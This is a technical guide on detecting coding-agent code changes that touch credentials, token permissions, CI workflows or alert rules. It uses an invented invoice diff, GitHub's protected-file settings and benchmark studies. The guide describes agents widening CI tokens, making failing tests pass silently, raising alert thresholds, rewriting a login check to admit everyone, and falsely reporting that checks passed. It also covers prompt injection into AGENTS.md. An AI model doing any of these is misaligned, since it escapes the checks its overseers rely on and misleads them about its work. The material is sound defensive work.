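# Flagging agent-authored code changes that touch credentials, permissions, CI configuration or monitoring

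## What an agent's code change can alter besides the program

Coding agents are programs, built on large language models, that edit source code to complete a written task such as fixing a reported bug. The repository, the folder of files they work in, usually holds more than the program. It may include passwords and keys, settings that grant access to other systems, instructions for the automated tests, and rules for alerting an engineer when something breaks. An agent can edit any of these while fixing a bug. Flagging such edits means comparing the agent's changes with its assigned task, and stopping or reviewing changes to sensitive settings that the task does not explain.

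### From a task to merged code

GitHub, a widely used code-hosting service, offers a coding agent. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes how the agent researches a repository, makes a plan and changes code on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared version unchanged. The result is a diff, which lists the lines added, removed or changed in each file since the previous version. A hunk is one contiguous block of changed lines within a diff. One file can contain several unrelated hunks, so a reviewer may want to keep one and reject another.

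The changes then go into a pull request, a proposal with a title and description. They become part of the shared code when someone merges it. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, a reviewer finds the diff under one tab and the results of automated tests and builds under another, and a separate status shows what still blocks merging.

Those automated results come from continuous integration (CI), which builds and tests each proposed change and often deploys it. A workflow file specifies what CI runs, when, and with what access. GitHub requires teams to store workflow files in the repository's `.github/workflows` directory, so edits to them appear in a diff alongside edits to the program.

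CI jobs often need to act on the repository, such as by labelling a pull request or publishing a release. To do this, they use an access token, which works like a password for software and grants a limited set of rights. GitHub's standard token is called `GITHUB_TOKEN`. In the announcement that introduced the current way of limiting it, GitHub (2021) says that the system generates a new token for each job and that the token expires when the job ends. A `permissions` entry in the workflow file sets the token's access to read, write or none, separately for code, issues, deployments and other areas.

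An alert rule takes effect after release, when monitoring software checks a measurement of the running system and notifies someone if it meets the rule's condition. One sample rule in *Alerting rules*, part of the manual for the common monitoring tool Prometheus, fires when average response time stays above half a second for ten minutes. Both numbers are plain text in a file, and changing either takes a few keystrokes.

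### The four watched surfaces

A watched surface is a file or setting that triggers a check when it changes. The four groups of watched surfaces are credentials, permissions, CI configuration and monitoring. A harmful edit to any of them can be very small.

An agent that cannot get a test to connect to a database might paste the real key into a settings file and commit it, exposing the key to everyone who can read the repository. Changing a single word in a workflow file can also widen a token's permissions from read to write. On GitHub, `contents: read` lets a job list the commits in a repository, while `contents: write` lets it create a release.

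In CI configuration, the line `continue-on-error: true` allows a job to pass when one of its steps fails. If a change adds this line to the test step, a failing test no longer fails the build. In monitoring, if a change raises an alert's threshold, problems below the new threshold no longer trigger the alert.

Each group is a set of settings, and one file can hold settings from more than one group. A workflow file, for example, typically contains both the token's rights (permissions) and the test steps (CI configuration).

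Many edits to these files are legitimate. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) treats CI pipelines and container settings as things a new feature often needs to reach production, and most of the agent pull requests in the study that mix program code with infrastructure touch CI files. The presence of a watched file in a diff is therefore weak evidence of a problem, and whether the task explains the edit matters more.

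### An invented example: the invoice diff

In this invented example, a company gives a coding agent the task "fix the rounding error in invoice totals". Under the company's standing rules, every bug fix should include a test. The agent opens a pull request that changes five files.

| File | What the edit does | Kind of edit | Watched surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoice.py` | Corrects the rounding | Requested | None |
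| `test_invoice.py` | Adds a test of the corrected totals | Requested, through the standing rule | None |
| `requirements.txt` | Adds a library that the fix imports | Mechanically required | None |
| `ci.yml`, first hunk | Widens the CI token from read to write | Unrequested | Permissions |
| `ci.yml`, second hunk | Lets the test step fail without failing the build | Unrequested | CI configuration |
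| `alerts.yml` | Raises the billing-error alert from 1% to 5% | Unrequested | Monitoring |

A requested edit is one the task asks for. A mechanically required edit is one the task doesn't name but the requested change needs in order to work. For example, the company never mentioned `requirements.txt`, but if the library is missing, the import in `invoice.py` fails and so does the fix. An unrequested edit is neither asked for nor mechanically required.

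Undoing an edit is a quick way to tell the last two apart. Removing the new line from `requirements.txt` breaks the invoice code, but the totals still come out right without the two hunks in `ci.yml` and the one in `alerts.yml`.

The new test is harder to classify. The rounding fix works without it, so by the task's wording alone it would count as unrequested, but the company's standing rule calls for it. Such expectations are common. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, a guide for human reviewers, tells them to require a test that fails on the old behaviour whenever the change is more than trivial. Where no such rule exists, the test is an unrequested edit, like a tidied comment or a clearer variable name, and few reviewers would object to any of these. Most of the concern is about one part of this broad category.

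### Environment-targeting changes

An environment-targeting change is an unrequested edit that does not serve the assigned task and that alters the agent's access, the checks on its work or the record of its actions. Three hunks in the invoice diff fit this definition.

The wider token effectively gives the agent more access, because the CI job that holds it runs code the agent wrote, and that code can use any rights the job has. The test step checks the agent's work before the merge, and the billing alert checks it after release. If the new rounding code gets 3% of invoices wrong, the new alert rule won't notify anyone, though the old one would have notified an engineer.

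Nothing in the definition refers to motive. It asks what the edit does and whether anyone authorised it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, draw a similar line for a wider class of behaviour, which they measured in four agent products. They call an action *op* overeager when

$$op \notin A \;\wedge\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{write}_{op} \neq \varnothing \;\vee\; \Delta\Sigma^{read}_{op} \cap R_{sensitive} \neq \varnothing\right)$$

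An action counts if the user's request does not authorise it, either openly or by implication, and it either changes something in the environment (files, running processes or network connections) or reads from a sensitive place on a list drawn up in advance, such as the directory that holds login keys. An intention that the agent never acts on does not count.

Qu and colleagues' leading example is a request to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is an old settings file that holds the only copy of the production credentials. An agent that deletes all five has completed the task, since the rubbish is gone, but has also destroyed the credentials. They class this as a failure of authorisation, separate from any lack of skill.

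Overeager actions and environment-targeting changes overlap only partly. Deleting the credentials is overeager and touches a watched surface, but it gives the agent no new access and removes no check on its work. A diff also records only what an agent wrote. If the agent opened a file of keys without changing it, the formula above counts the action, but the diff does not show it.

Leaving out motive means that honest mistakes count, and each of the three invoice hunks could easily be one. The agent may have wanted to get past an unrelated test that kept failing at random. A CI step may have stopped with a "permission denied" message, and a wider token was the obvious fix. The agent may have expected the corrected totals to set off the billing alert for a day or two. The changed lines don't show any of these reasons, and they have the same effect whatever the reason. A token with write access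 is just as useful to an attacker if the agent widened it by accident.

A count of environment-targeting changes doesn't separate carelessness from anything worse, so a high count is no evidence that an agent was trying to escape oversight. This limitation is tolerable for someone deciding whether to merge, because the right response to the hunk is much the same in both cases. Someone investigating the agent itself would need other evidence, such as its session log.

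### Why passing tests do not settle the matter

A reviewer who sees that all checks have passed may reasonably conclude that the diff is safe. There are two problems with this.

One problem is test coverage. The tests in the example run the invoice code, but none checks whether the 5% threshold in `alerts.yml` is sensible or what rights the token has. All of them could legitimately pass with the three unrequested hunks in place.

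The diff can also change the checks run on it. GitHub's *Workflows* explains that each run uses the version of the workflow file in the commit that triggered it. For an ordinary pull request, that commit is a trial merge of the proposed changes into the shared code, according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*. So when the agent submits the invoice diff, CI uses the agent's version of `ci.yml`. If the new rounding code is wrong, the test step fails, but the edited setting lets the job pass and the pull request shows a successful check.

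Soualhi and Suleiman call this a circular verification failure and conclude that a passing status then gives "zero independent assurance" about the build. They connect it to poisoned pipeline execution, an attack in which an outsider rewrites the workflow to run their own code on the build machines. For many of the changes they studied, the automated check was the only visible inspection. In their matched comparison samples, drawn from pull requests of June and July 2025, between 43% and 56% of the agent pull requests that mixed program code with infrastructure merged without a comment or review from anyone other than the author. They studied only merged pull requests in public projects with more than 100 stars, so the share in private company code could be quite different.

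The wider token takes effect before the merge for the same reason: the run that tests the pull request uses the edited `permissions` entry. GitHub normally reduces the token to read-only when a pull request comes from a fork (a contributor's separate copy of the repository). That limit does not apply when an agent pushes to a branch of the repository itself, although an organisation's owners can restrict write access centrally.

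GitHub's `pull_request_target` trigger takes the workflow from the default branch, normally the main shared version, so edits in the pull request cannot change it. It suits jobs that label or comment on a pull request, but it is a poor way to run tests because it can give the job a token with write access. GitHub advises against using it to build or run the proposed code.

An agent can also weaken CI without editing a workflow file. GitHub's reviewer guide warns that some agents, faced with a failing build, delete the tests, skip the code style check, or add `|| true` to a test command, which makes the command report success even if it fails. The guide gives no figures for how often this occurs. It tells reviewers to look at changes to workflows, test settings and build scripts before they read any program code, and to stop at any weakening of CI until someone justifies it.

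### The order of the steps

It takes six steps to catch the three hunks in the invoice diff without delaying the rounding fix. The second step, writing the scope, comes before anyone reads the diff, because someone who writes it afterwards is likely to widen it to cover whatever the diff changes.

1. Draw up the watch list of files and settings. At the invented company it has to include `ci.yml` and `alerts.yml`.
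2. Record the authorised scope, meaning what the assigned task allows the agent to change.
3. Run the scope check, which compares the diff with the authorised scope and picks out the edits that the task does not explain.
4. Run the effect check, which compares what a setting allowed before the edit with what it allows after.
5. Route the flagged change: block it, hold it or ask a person to review it.
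6. Measure the errors, both the harmless changes that the rules flag and the environment-targeting changes that they miss.

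## Choosing which files and settings to watch

A watch list can identify sensitive edits using path rules or content rules. A path rule flags any change to files with a given name or location, such as those under `.github/workflows`. A content rule checks the text of the changed lines and can flag, for example, any line that sets a token's permissions.

Path rules take little compute, and an agent can't get around one by wording an edit differently. But they flag a spelling correction in a comment the same way as a change that gives a token broader permissions. A content rule can tell those two edits apart and works in any file, though it only finds what it has a pattern for. Most projects will need both, because some watched settings have fixed locations and others can appear anywhere in the code.

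### CI configuration and permissions

CI configuration files are the easiest to find. GitHub runs workflow files only from `.github/workflows`, so one path rule covers them all. Moving a workflow file out of that directory still triggers the rule because the diff shows a deletion, and the moved file no longer runs.

CI workflow files belong first on the list because they can access secrets. Elastic, a search and security software company, describes a September 2025 campaign that compromised 327 GitHub users across 817 repositories. The attackers injected workflow files and stole 3,325 secrets. These attackers were people, but an agent that can edit a workflow file has the same kind of access.

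Elastic's free `cicd-abuse-detector` starts with path rules. They cover core CI files such as workflow definitions and Makefiles (lists of build commands), build and release files such as package manifests and deployment scripts, and editor settings such as `.vscode/tasks.json`. More than 50 content rules then search the changed lines for warning signs, including any reference to a stored secret. Finally, a language model interprets the matches.

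Elastic's detector truncates each file's diff at 10,000 characters. Elastic set the limit per file because an attacker could get around a single limit for the whole diff by padding a harmless file until the bad edit fell past the cutoff. Padding the workflow file itself might still work, so a team that copies this design should flag any file whose diff reaches the limit.

Elastic modelled its patterns on attack tools and past incidents, many of which involved stolen secrets. A team watching its own agents should check that the patterns also cover changes that weaken tests, such as adding `continue-on-error: true`.

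A CI token's permissions are set in the workflow file, so the path rule already catches any change to them. A content rule on `permissions` entries can pick out the relevant part of the diff. Elastic's threat model lists two additions to look for: `permissions: write-all`, which grants every write permission, and `id-token: write`, which lets a job request an identity token that cloud services may accept in place of a password.

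Other access policies are part of ordinary code. A web application may check a user's role in dozens of functions, and a database script may grant a new right in one line. A content rule can search for words like `grant` or `is_admin`, but it will match constantly in an application that manages user accounts. Where the code allows it, moving the access checks into one directory and adding a path rule for that directory is usually better.

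### The default list in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub's automation. GitHub designed it on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't (*Under the hood*, 2026), so the agent has read-only access. When it finishes, the system exports the agent's commits as a patch, a file of changes that another program can apply. A separate job with write access turns the patch into a pull request.

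Before accepting the patch, the system checks its files against a list of protected files. The default list, in GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, contains only path rules.

| Entry | What it matches | What an unwatched edit could do |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency manifests and lockfiles | Filenames such as `package.json`, `go.mod` and `requirements.txt`, anywhere in the repository | Bring in a malicious library, whose code then runs in CI and in the product |
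| Agent instruction files | `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and similar, plus directories such as `.agents/` and `.claude/` | Change how later agents behave |
| Common documentation | `README.md`, `CONTRIBUTING.md`, `SECURITY.md` and similar | Plant text that later agents load as background |
| Repository settings | Everything under `.github/` | Change workflows, or the settings of GitHub's dependency updater |
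| Hook directories | Everything under `.githooks/` and `.husky/` | Run a script on a developer's machine, or remove a check that runs there before each commit |
| `CODEOWNERS` | The filename, anywhere in the repository | Remove the people who must approve changes to a file |
| `DESIGN.md` | The filename, anywhere in the repository | Change the standing design guidance that agents follow |
| Top-level dot-directories | Any directory at the repository root whose name begins with a dot | Change editor and tool settings, some of which start commands automatically |

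GitHub says it aims to prevent supply chain attacks, in which an agent changes dependencies, CI or agent instructions. The agent might do this by accident or because of prompt injection, where hostile instructions are hidden in text it reads. Changes to instruction files are especially worrying because they continue to affect agents after the pull request is merged. If one run adds "skip the tests when they are slow" to `AGENTS.md`, agents in later runs will treat it as project policy.

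Which instruction files are protected depends on the agent product the workflow uses. GitHub lists `CLAUDE.md` under Claude and `AGENTS.md` under Copilot and Codex. The system adds the entries for the active product, so a project that runs several agents should check that each workflow also protects the other agents' files.

Unlike the other entries, the dot-directory rule tests the first character of a directory's name, so nobody has to know the name in advance. If a new editor keeps its settings in `.neweditor/`, the rule will cover that directory starting with the patch that creates it. Creating such a directory can be enough to cause harm, because a file in `.vscode/` can make the editor run a command as soon as someone opens the project folder. Elastic's detector includes a pattern for that setting.

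GitHub seems to have added the dot-directory rule after the list was already in use. An apparently earlier version of GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* covers manifests, instruction files, `.github/` and `.agents/`, but has no dot-directory rule and no hook directories. A team that copied the earlier list would need to update its copy.

The rule also flags harmless files, because tools keep those in dot-directories too. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asks for permission before editing such directories. On its user forum, philkuz complained in *Cursor agent in worktree always asks for permission to create .cursor/workspace/pr-body.txt* of an approval prompt every time the agent wrote the text of a pull request description. The prompts stopped once the file moved to an ordinary folder, though it was equally harmless in both places, because a path rule checks a file's location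 and not its contents.

As GitHub words it, the rule covers only top-level directories. It doesn't cover single files such as `.env`, where many projects keep passwords, or dot-directories inside other folders.

The largest gap is monitoring. No entry covers alert rules, logging settings or telemetry (the measurements a running program reports about itself). An agent could raise every alert threshold in a repository without touching a protected file if the alert files were in an ordinary folder. The list also has no entry for access checks in application code, or for the scripts and test settings that CI uses from other folders. Key files have no entry of their own because a separate check looks for leaked secrets.

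### Two exemptions with similar names

A project can exempt files from protection in two main ways. Their names are easy to confuse, and they have opposite effects.

The `exclude` list in the `protected-files` setting removes entries from the protected set. If a project excludes `CHANGELOG.md`, an agent's edits to that file reach the pull request without a flag. An entry can be a filename or a path prefix. Excluding `.cursor/` also switches off the dot-directory rule for that directory.

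The `excluded-files` setting removes matching files from the patch. The agent can still edit them, but its edits never reach the commit, so the system doesn't check them against the protected list. GitHub suggests this setting for generated files, such as everything in a `dist/` folder.

An `exclude` entry needs the stricter review, because it lets sensitive edits through. The reviewer should ask which task needs it and whether a narrower entry would do. For example, excluding `package.json` so that an agent can update one small tool appears to exempt every `package.json` in the repository. Where the exemption is necessary, a content rule can still flag sensitive edits to the file. An agent that maintains `AGENTS.md` might add build instructions freely, while any line that mentions tests or permissions goes to a person.

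An `excluded-files` pattern can't let a bad edit in, but it can break a change by removing a file the change needs. For example, if the pattern `**/*.lock` strips a lockfile, which records the exact version of each library, the manifest can change while the lockfile stays the same. The merged code may then install different versions from the ones the agent tested. The reviewer should confirm that the build recreates every file the pattern matches.

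The second is lost evidence, because if an agent weakens a workflow file and the system strips the edit, the pull request shows no trace of the attempt. A team that wants to study its agents' behaviour has to save the full diff before the system strips anything.

A project can also set the whole policy to `allowed`, which switches off protection for every file. Even then, the standard CI token can't push changes to workflow files. To let an agent change them, the project must add the line `allow-workflows: true` and set up a separate GitHub App, an account for software with its own permissions. GitHub's *Glossary* explains that this keeps the extra permission visible in the workflow's source. A reviewer can search for that line to find every workflow whose agent may rewrite CI.

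### Credentials

A pasted key can appear in any file, so detecting credentials requires rules that check file contents. The usual method is secret scanning, which relies on two main tests.

The first test looks for known formats, since many services issue keys with a recognisable pattern. Amazon's long-term access key IDs, for instance, begin with `AKIA`. Some formats include a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest, which lets a scanner reject random text that looks similar. This test raises few false alarms but misses any format that nobody has added yet.

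The second test measures how random a string looks, usually with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of the string's characters equal to $i$, and $H$ is in bits per character. The word `password` scores 2.75, while a string of 32 different characters scores 5. A scanner flags long strings that score above a chosen threshold.

The formula measures only how random a string looks, so it produces both kinds of error. It misses a real password if someone has chosen `password`. It also flags the identifier of a Git commit, a harmless string of digits and letters that looks as random as a key. Scanners therefore also check the context, such as whether the variable is called `api_key`.

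GitHub Agentic Workflows checks for leaked secrets separately from its protected list. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a second AI agent that checks the patch for leaked secrets, malicious code and violations of scope before anything reaches the repository. Projects can also add conventional scanners such as TruffleHog, which GitHub's sample configuration sets to report only secrets it has confirmed still work.

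Acting only on verified secrets reduces noise but may hide serious leaks. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) estimates that teams that do this miss 46% of critical secrets, because no automatic test exists for many types of key. GitGuardian sells secret scanning and has an interest in this conclusion, though the problem of untestable keys is real.

GitGuardian also counted secrets in AI-assisted commits. It scanned 1.94 billion public GitHub commits from 2025 and classed a commit as AI-assisted if an AI tool's account had made it or a "co-authored by" line named an AI tool. It looked most closely at Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of the commits with Claude Code as a named co-author, 3.2% contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

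The rate of secrets in Claude Code commits peaked in August at 31 per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for commits by people alone. By December it had fallen to 13, roughly the human rate. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in late September, but a change in how people used the tool could also explain it.

GitGuardian's yearly rate of 3.2% means at least 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, which is more than the 31 in its worst month. GitGuardian doesn't explain the mismatch, and the two series may use different counting rules, so the downward trend is a better guide than either level. From April, Claude Code commits also averaged about twice as many lines, which gave each commit more room for a secret. A person also chose to make each co-authored commit. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) classes GitGuardian's earlier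 figures, for 2024, as a vendor's measurement rather than peer-reviewed research.

A path rule for Model Context Protocol (MCP) settings files is a sensible addition to general scanning. MCP is a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools, and popular setup guides tell users to put keys directly in these files. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in them. Agents and their users also edit these files often.

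### Changes to how a program fetches secrets

A diff can widen access to secrets without containing one. Suppose an agent changes a workflow line from `secrets.TEST_DB_PASSWORD` to `secrets.PROD_DB_PASSWORD`. The job now receives the password to the live database instead of the test one, but a secret scanner would not flag the change because the diff contains only the names of the secrets.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that existing detectors look for secrets written directly in the code. They miss credentials that a program passes through environment variables (named values it receives at startup) or prints to its output, where a language model may read them.

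A separate content rule should therefore flag changed lines that refer to stored secrets, read environment variables or call a secrets manager, a service that supplies keys on request. Elastic's detector has such a pattern for secret references in workflow files. The rule will also flag improvements, such as replacing a pasted key with a call to the secrets manager. Reviewers should judge its matches against the task, because a change in how the program fetches a key may be part of that task, whereas a leaked key found by a scanner needs replacing whatever the task was.

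### Monitoring

Monitoring settings are the most scattered. Log statements, which record what a program is doing, appear throughout ordinary code. Alert rules usually have their own files, but Prometheus loads them from whatever location a team chooses, so no standard path rule can find them.

A content rule can find most log statements. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) used one to compare 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in 81 open-source repositories. In Python code, their rule matches `logging` or `logger` followed by a level such as `info` or `error`. When they checked a sample of 380 diffs by hand, about 96% of the matches were real log statements, and the rule had found 94% of the log statements present. It can miss statements that use a project's own logging functions, so each project has to add those functions by name.

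A rule that flags every change to a log statement would be too noisy. In the study, 941 of the 4,550 agent pull requests, or 20.7%, added, changed or removed a log statement. Edits reduce monitoring when they delete a log statement or move it to a lower level such as `debug`, which live systems often don't record. The 20.7% includes all kinds of edit, so it doesn't show how many flags a rule limited to those edits would raise.

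Agents changed logging less often than people did in 45 of the 77 repositories where either group changed it. The more common problem may therefore be log statements that agents leave out. A rule that checks changed lines can't find these, because they don't appear in the diff.

Written instructions were a weak safeguard. Agents followed only 5 of the 15 logging instructions that appeared in issues, the written descriptions of their tasks. Where a repository's instruction file asked for added logs, 3 of 36 pull requests included them, though some agents may never have loaded the file. The samples are small, but they suggest that a line in `AGENTS.md` asking agents to leave logging alone can't replace checking the diff. People corrected much of the logging afterwards, making 72.5% of the later edits to it, usually without leaving a review comment.

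Ouatiti and colleagues studied only log statements. It is hard to find published figures on how often agents edit alert rules or telemetry settings, or on how many of those edits are harmless. Monitoring is probably the least measured of the four surfaces.

Changes to alert rules are also hard to catch with content rules. In a Prometheus file, the line `alert: BillingErrors` names the alert and a separate `expr:` line holds the threshold. When an agent raises the threshold, only the `expr:` line changes, so a rule that searches changed lines for the word "alert" misses it. Searching whole files for both "alert" and "expr", then putting a path rule on every file that contains them, works better. The team should repeat the search regularly, since new alert files can appear in any folder.

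### The rule file itself

The watch list should include the file that defines it, because that file also controls how the agent's work is checked. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the protected-files setting is at the top of the workflow's source file, which the default rule for `.github/` covers if the file is in its usual place. A project that excludes `.github/` therefore removes protection from the watch list as well as from CI. The system translates each source file into a `.lock.yml` file, which GitHub runs. Reviewers need to look at both files, because an edit to the `.lock.yml` file alone can change the rules.

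Lists also go out of date by accident. *fix(ci): align protected file checks* (overtrue, 2026) corrected a list that still named a deleted document and omitted a settings file marked as protected in the project's `AGENTS.md`. The project had kept its list in two places, and the two no longer matched. Keeping a single list avoids this, and a simple automated test can report any entry that names a missing file.

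It is safer to keep a second copy of the most important rules where the agent can't edit it. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) describes a setting that requires approval from named teams for chosen files and folders. Administrators manage it in GitHub's settings, so a pull request can't change it. `CODEOWNERS` serves a similar purpose but is an ordinary file in the repository that a pull request can edit. Elastic's *GitHub Actions Workflow Modification Blocked*, a guide to investigating refused workflow edits, recommends a `CODEOWNERS` entry for `.github/workflows/` together with required reviews.

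### Which invoice files match

The invented company keeps `ci.yml` in `.github/workflows/` and `alerts.yml` in `monitoring/`. It uses GitHub's default list and adds a path rule for `monitoring/` and content rules for secrets, logging, permissions and weakened tests.

| File | GitHub's default list | The company's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| `invoice.py` | No match | No match: the changed lines contain no secret or log statement |
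| `test_invoice.py` | No match | No match |
| `requirements.txt` | Match, by filename | No match |
| `ci.yml` | Match, by the path `.github/` | Two matches by content: `contents: write` and `continue-on-error: true` |
| `alerts.yml` | No match | Match, by the path `monitoring/` |

The default list alone would flag two of the five files and miss the change to the billing alert. One of those two, `requirements.txt`, contains only the library that the rounding fix needs. Dependencies are outside the four watched surfaces, but GitHub protects them because a new library's code runs with whatever access the CI job has. The company can reasonably keep that rule and rely on the comparison with the task to clear the edit.

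The path match on `ci.yml` covers the whole file, while the content rules report the wider token and the weakened test step separately.

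## Recording what the task allows

Both hunks in the invented company's `ci.yml` match the watch list, and would match it even if someone had requested them. A reviewer needs the task's authorised scope to tell requested changes from unrequested ones. The company can list the permitted files itself, infer them from the task text, or approve a plan that the agent writes before it starts.

### Three sources for the scope

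An explicit list of allowed files or folders is the easiest record to check. A person writes the list, and a short program compares it with the files in the diff. The person has to know the files in advance, which is simple for a recurring job such as updating a changelog but harder for a new bug, because the cause may be in a file nobody expected. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests pre-approved templates for common kinds of task, which are easier to verify but less flexible.

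Inferring the scope works even when the task names no files, as with "fix the rounding error in invoice totals". Someone who knows the code can work out which files are likely to change, but this takes time on every task. A model is faster but makes more mistakes. *CAPMAS* (2026), a system for limiting what agents can access, includes a trained model that picks tools from the wording of a request. It chose exactly the right set from 3,176 tools about 91% of the time. The requests were synthetic, and each tool came with a plain description. Source files often have no description, so picking the files for a bug fix is probably harder.

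*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling a model to be stricter might reduce the unused or sensitive grants, but it would probably also make the model leave out more of the permissions the task needs.

A model can also infer the scope from the wrong text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) treats `README.md`, `AGENTS.md` and comments in source files as untrusted because of the risk of prompt injection. It is safer to infer the scope from the task text and a list of filenames, before the model reads any file's contents. On a public project the task itself may be an outsider's bug report, so a maintainer should confirm the inferred scope. *Authorization Architectures* describes a version of this check in which the system proposes a readable scope and the user approves, narrows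 or rejects it, though this requires the user's attention.

To write a plan for approval, the agent reads the code and then lists what it expects to change. An approved plan is the source most likely to include `requirements.txt`, because the agent has already chosen which library to import. Many plans contain the necessary detail. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that files and locations were among the three most common contents of plan files in open-source projects.

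The weakness of a plan written by the agent is that the agent drafts its own limits. If the plan includes "update CI so that the build passes" and a busy reviewer approves it, weakening a test step is within the approved scope. The reviewer can skim the ordinary source files in a plan but should question every entry that matches the watch list. Before the first edit, the team also needs to save the approved plan somewhere the agent can't change it.

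### Why the pull request description comes too late

The agent writes the pull request description after making its changes. If that text counted as the scope, the agent could authorise any edit by describing it. "Gave the CI token write access so the new test can run" would cover the first hunk in `ci.yml`, whether or not the test needs write access. Descriptions may also fail to match the diff, which is a separate problem, but even an accurate description does not authorise the change.

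An agent's own account of its change can be convincing. In one run that Qu and colleagues recorded, the task was to make a failing test pass on an admin page that returned "unauthorized". Claude Code rewrote the login check to let everyone through, leaving a comment where the check should have been. In its closing message, it listed this as the fix and named the right file and function. A reviewer who treated that message as the record of what the task allowed would have found the edit fully explained.

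Closing reports also contain plain errors. *AgentLens* (2026) collected 32 reviews of how well coding agents had followed their instructions. At least 10 noted verification failures, including cases where an agent claimed that all checks had passed when some had failed or the tools were missing. Other reviews found edits to forbidden files or final summaries that left out the required count of changed files.

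### The `allowed-files` setting

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a project can use the `allowed-files` setting to list patterns for the files an agent may change. GitHub then refuses any patch containing a file that matches none of the patterns, even if that file is ordinary source code.

In these patterns, a single `*` doesn't cross a folder boundary, so `.github/workflows/*.yml` covers only files directly in that folder, while `.github/**` covers everything below `.github/`. A bare filename matches only the file at the top of the repository, so `requirements.txt` doesn't permit changes to `billing/requirements.txt`. The project would need `**/requirements.txt` for that. In the protected-files list, however, a bare filename matches files in any folder.

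The two checks are independent, and a patch has to pass both. If a project adds `.github/workflows/ci.yml` to `allowed-files`, the agent still can't change it, because the protected-files check blocks the change. GitHub instructs projects to set the protected-files policy to `allowed` as well. That setting alone would remove protection from every file, but a narrow `allowed-files` list still prevents the agent from changing the others. Files that the project strips from the patch with `excluded-files` skip both checks.

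The setting is part of the workflow's source, so all tasks that run through one workflow share a list. That suits an agent with a single recurring job better than one that fixes a different bug each time. Like any path rule, the setting also ignores the content of an edit. If `ci.yml` is on the list and the protected-files policy permits changes to it, an edit that gives a token broader permissions passes.

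### What agents do when nobody states the limits

Qu and colleagues' benchmark gives some idea of how much a written scope matters. They ran its 500 harmless tasks on four agent products with six underlying models, for about 7,500 runs in total. Each task has a set of authorised actions, fixed in advance, which is the $A$ in their formula for an overeager action.

They also ran a paired test on a separate set of 76 tasks. Each task had two versions, identical except that one included a "Scope of consent" block setting out what the agent could and couldn't do. Without the block, the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6.

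The true effect may be much smaller. Qu and colleagues picked those 76 tasks by hand. On the full benchmark, where the wording, the number of files and other features also varied, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs with no stated limits and 11.8% with explicit ones. A gap of 2.6 points on samples of that size could easily be chance. Writing the scope into the prompt takes almost no effort and probably helps, but the diff still needs checking against that scope.

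*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared standing instructions in files such as `AGENTS.md` with the commits that agents then made. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but there was a sharp split between instructions they followed consistently and ones they never followed. Without testing, a team can't assume that agents will consistently follow an instruction such as "do not edit CI".

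The agent product affected how often agents overstepped more than the model did. OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. The researchers had switched off confirmation prompts, so the low figures can't be explained by people refusing requests.

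The benchmark tasks most like changes to credentials, permissions, CI configuration or monitoring are those that tempted the agent to change too much configuration. In a repeat of the benchmark, agents overstepped in 45% of runs on these tasks with Claude Code, 42% with Gemini CLI, 20% with Codex CLI and none with OpenHands. There were only 20 such tasks.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up benchmark, reversed the ranking. It found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks. OpenHands was now the worst of the same four products, averaging 36.16%, while the other three averaged between 11.20% and 16.08%. Part of the change comes from the counting rule, under which a run fails if the agent adds or deletes any file that the task didn't call for, even if a user would have accepted it.

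SNARE also steers its runs towards the situations that most often cause trouble and adds small pressures to the tasks, such as the line "Feel free to clean up anything else", which an agent could fairly read as permission. The researchers call the result an elicitation rate because it measures how often their method can provoke the behaviour, not how often the behaviour occurs in everyday work. Neither ranking justifies skipping the scope check for a particular product.

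Both benchmarks count actions on a machine, only some of which are edits that end up in a diff. A rate of 19.51% therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of pull requests contain an unauthorised hunk.

### How often the list is exceeded or wrong

Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what they call boundary contracts in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*. A contract gives files one of four roles: the agent may edit the file, may only read it, must involve it in the change, or must leave it alone. The "must involve" role covers cases like the invoice test, which isn't mentioned in the request. A separate agent drafts each contract from prepared notes on how the system's parts usually change together.

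The pilot covered 40 maintenance tasks in one company's repository. The same Codex-based agent did each task once with a contract and once without.

| Measure | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Extra edits | 56 | 22 |
| Expected edits left out | 62 | 34 |
| Tasks with all required tests | 11 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Fully acceptable patches | 9 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

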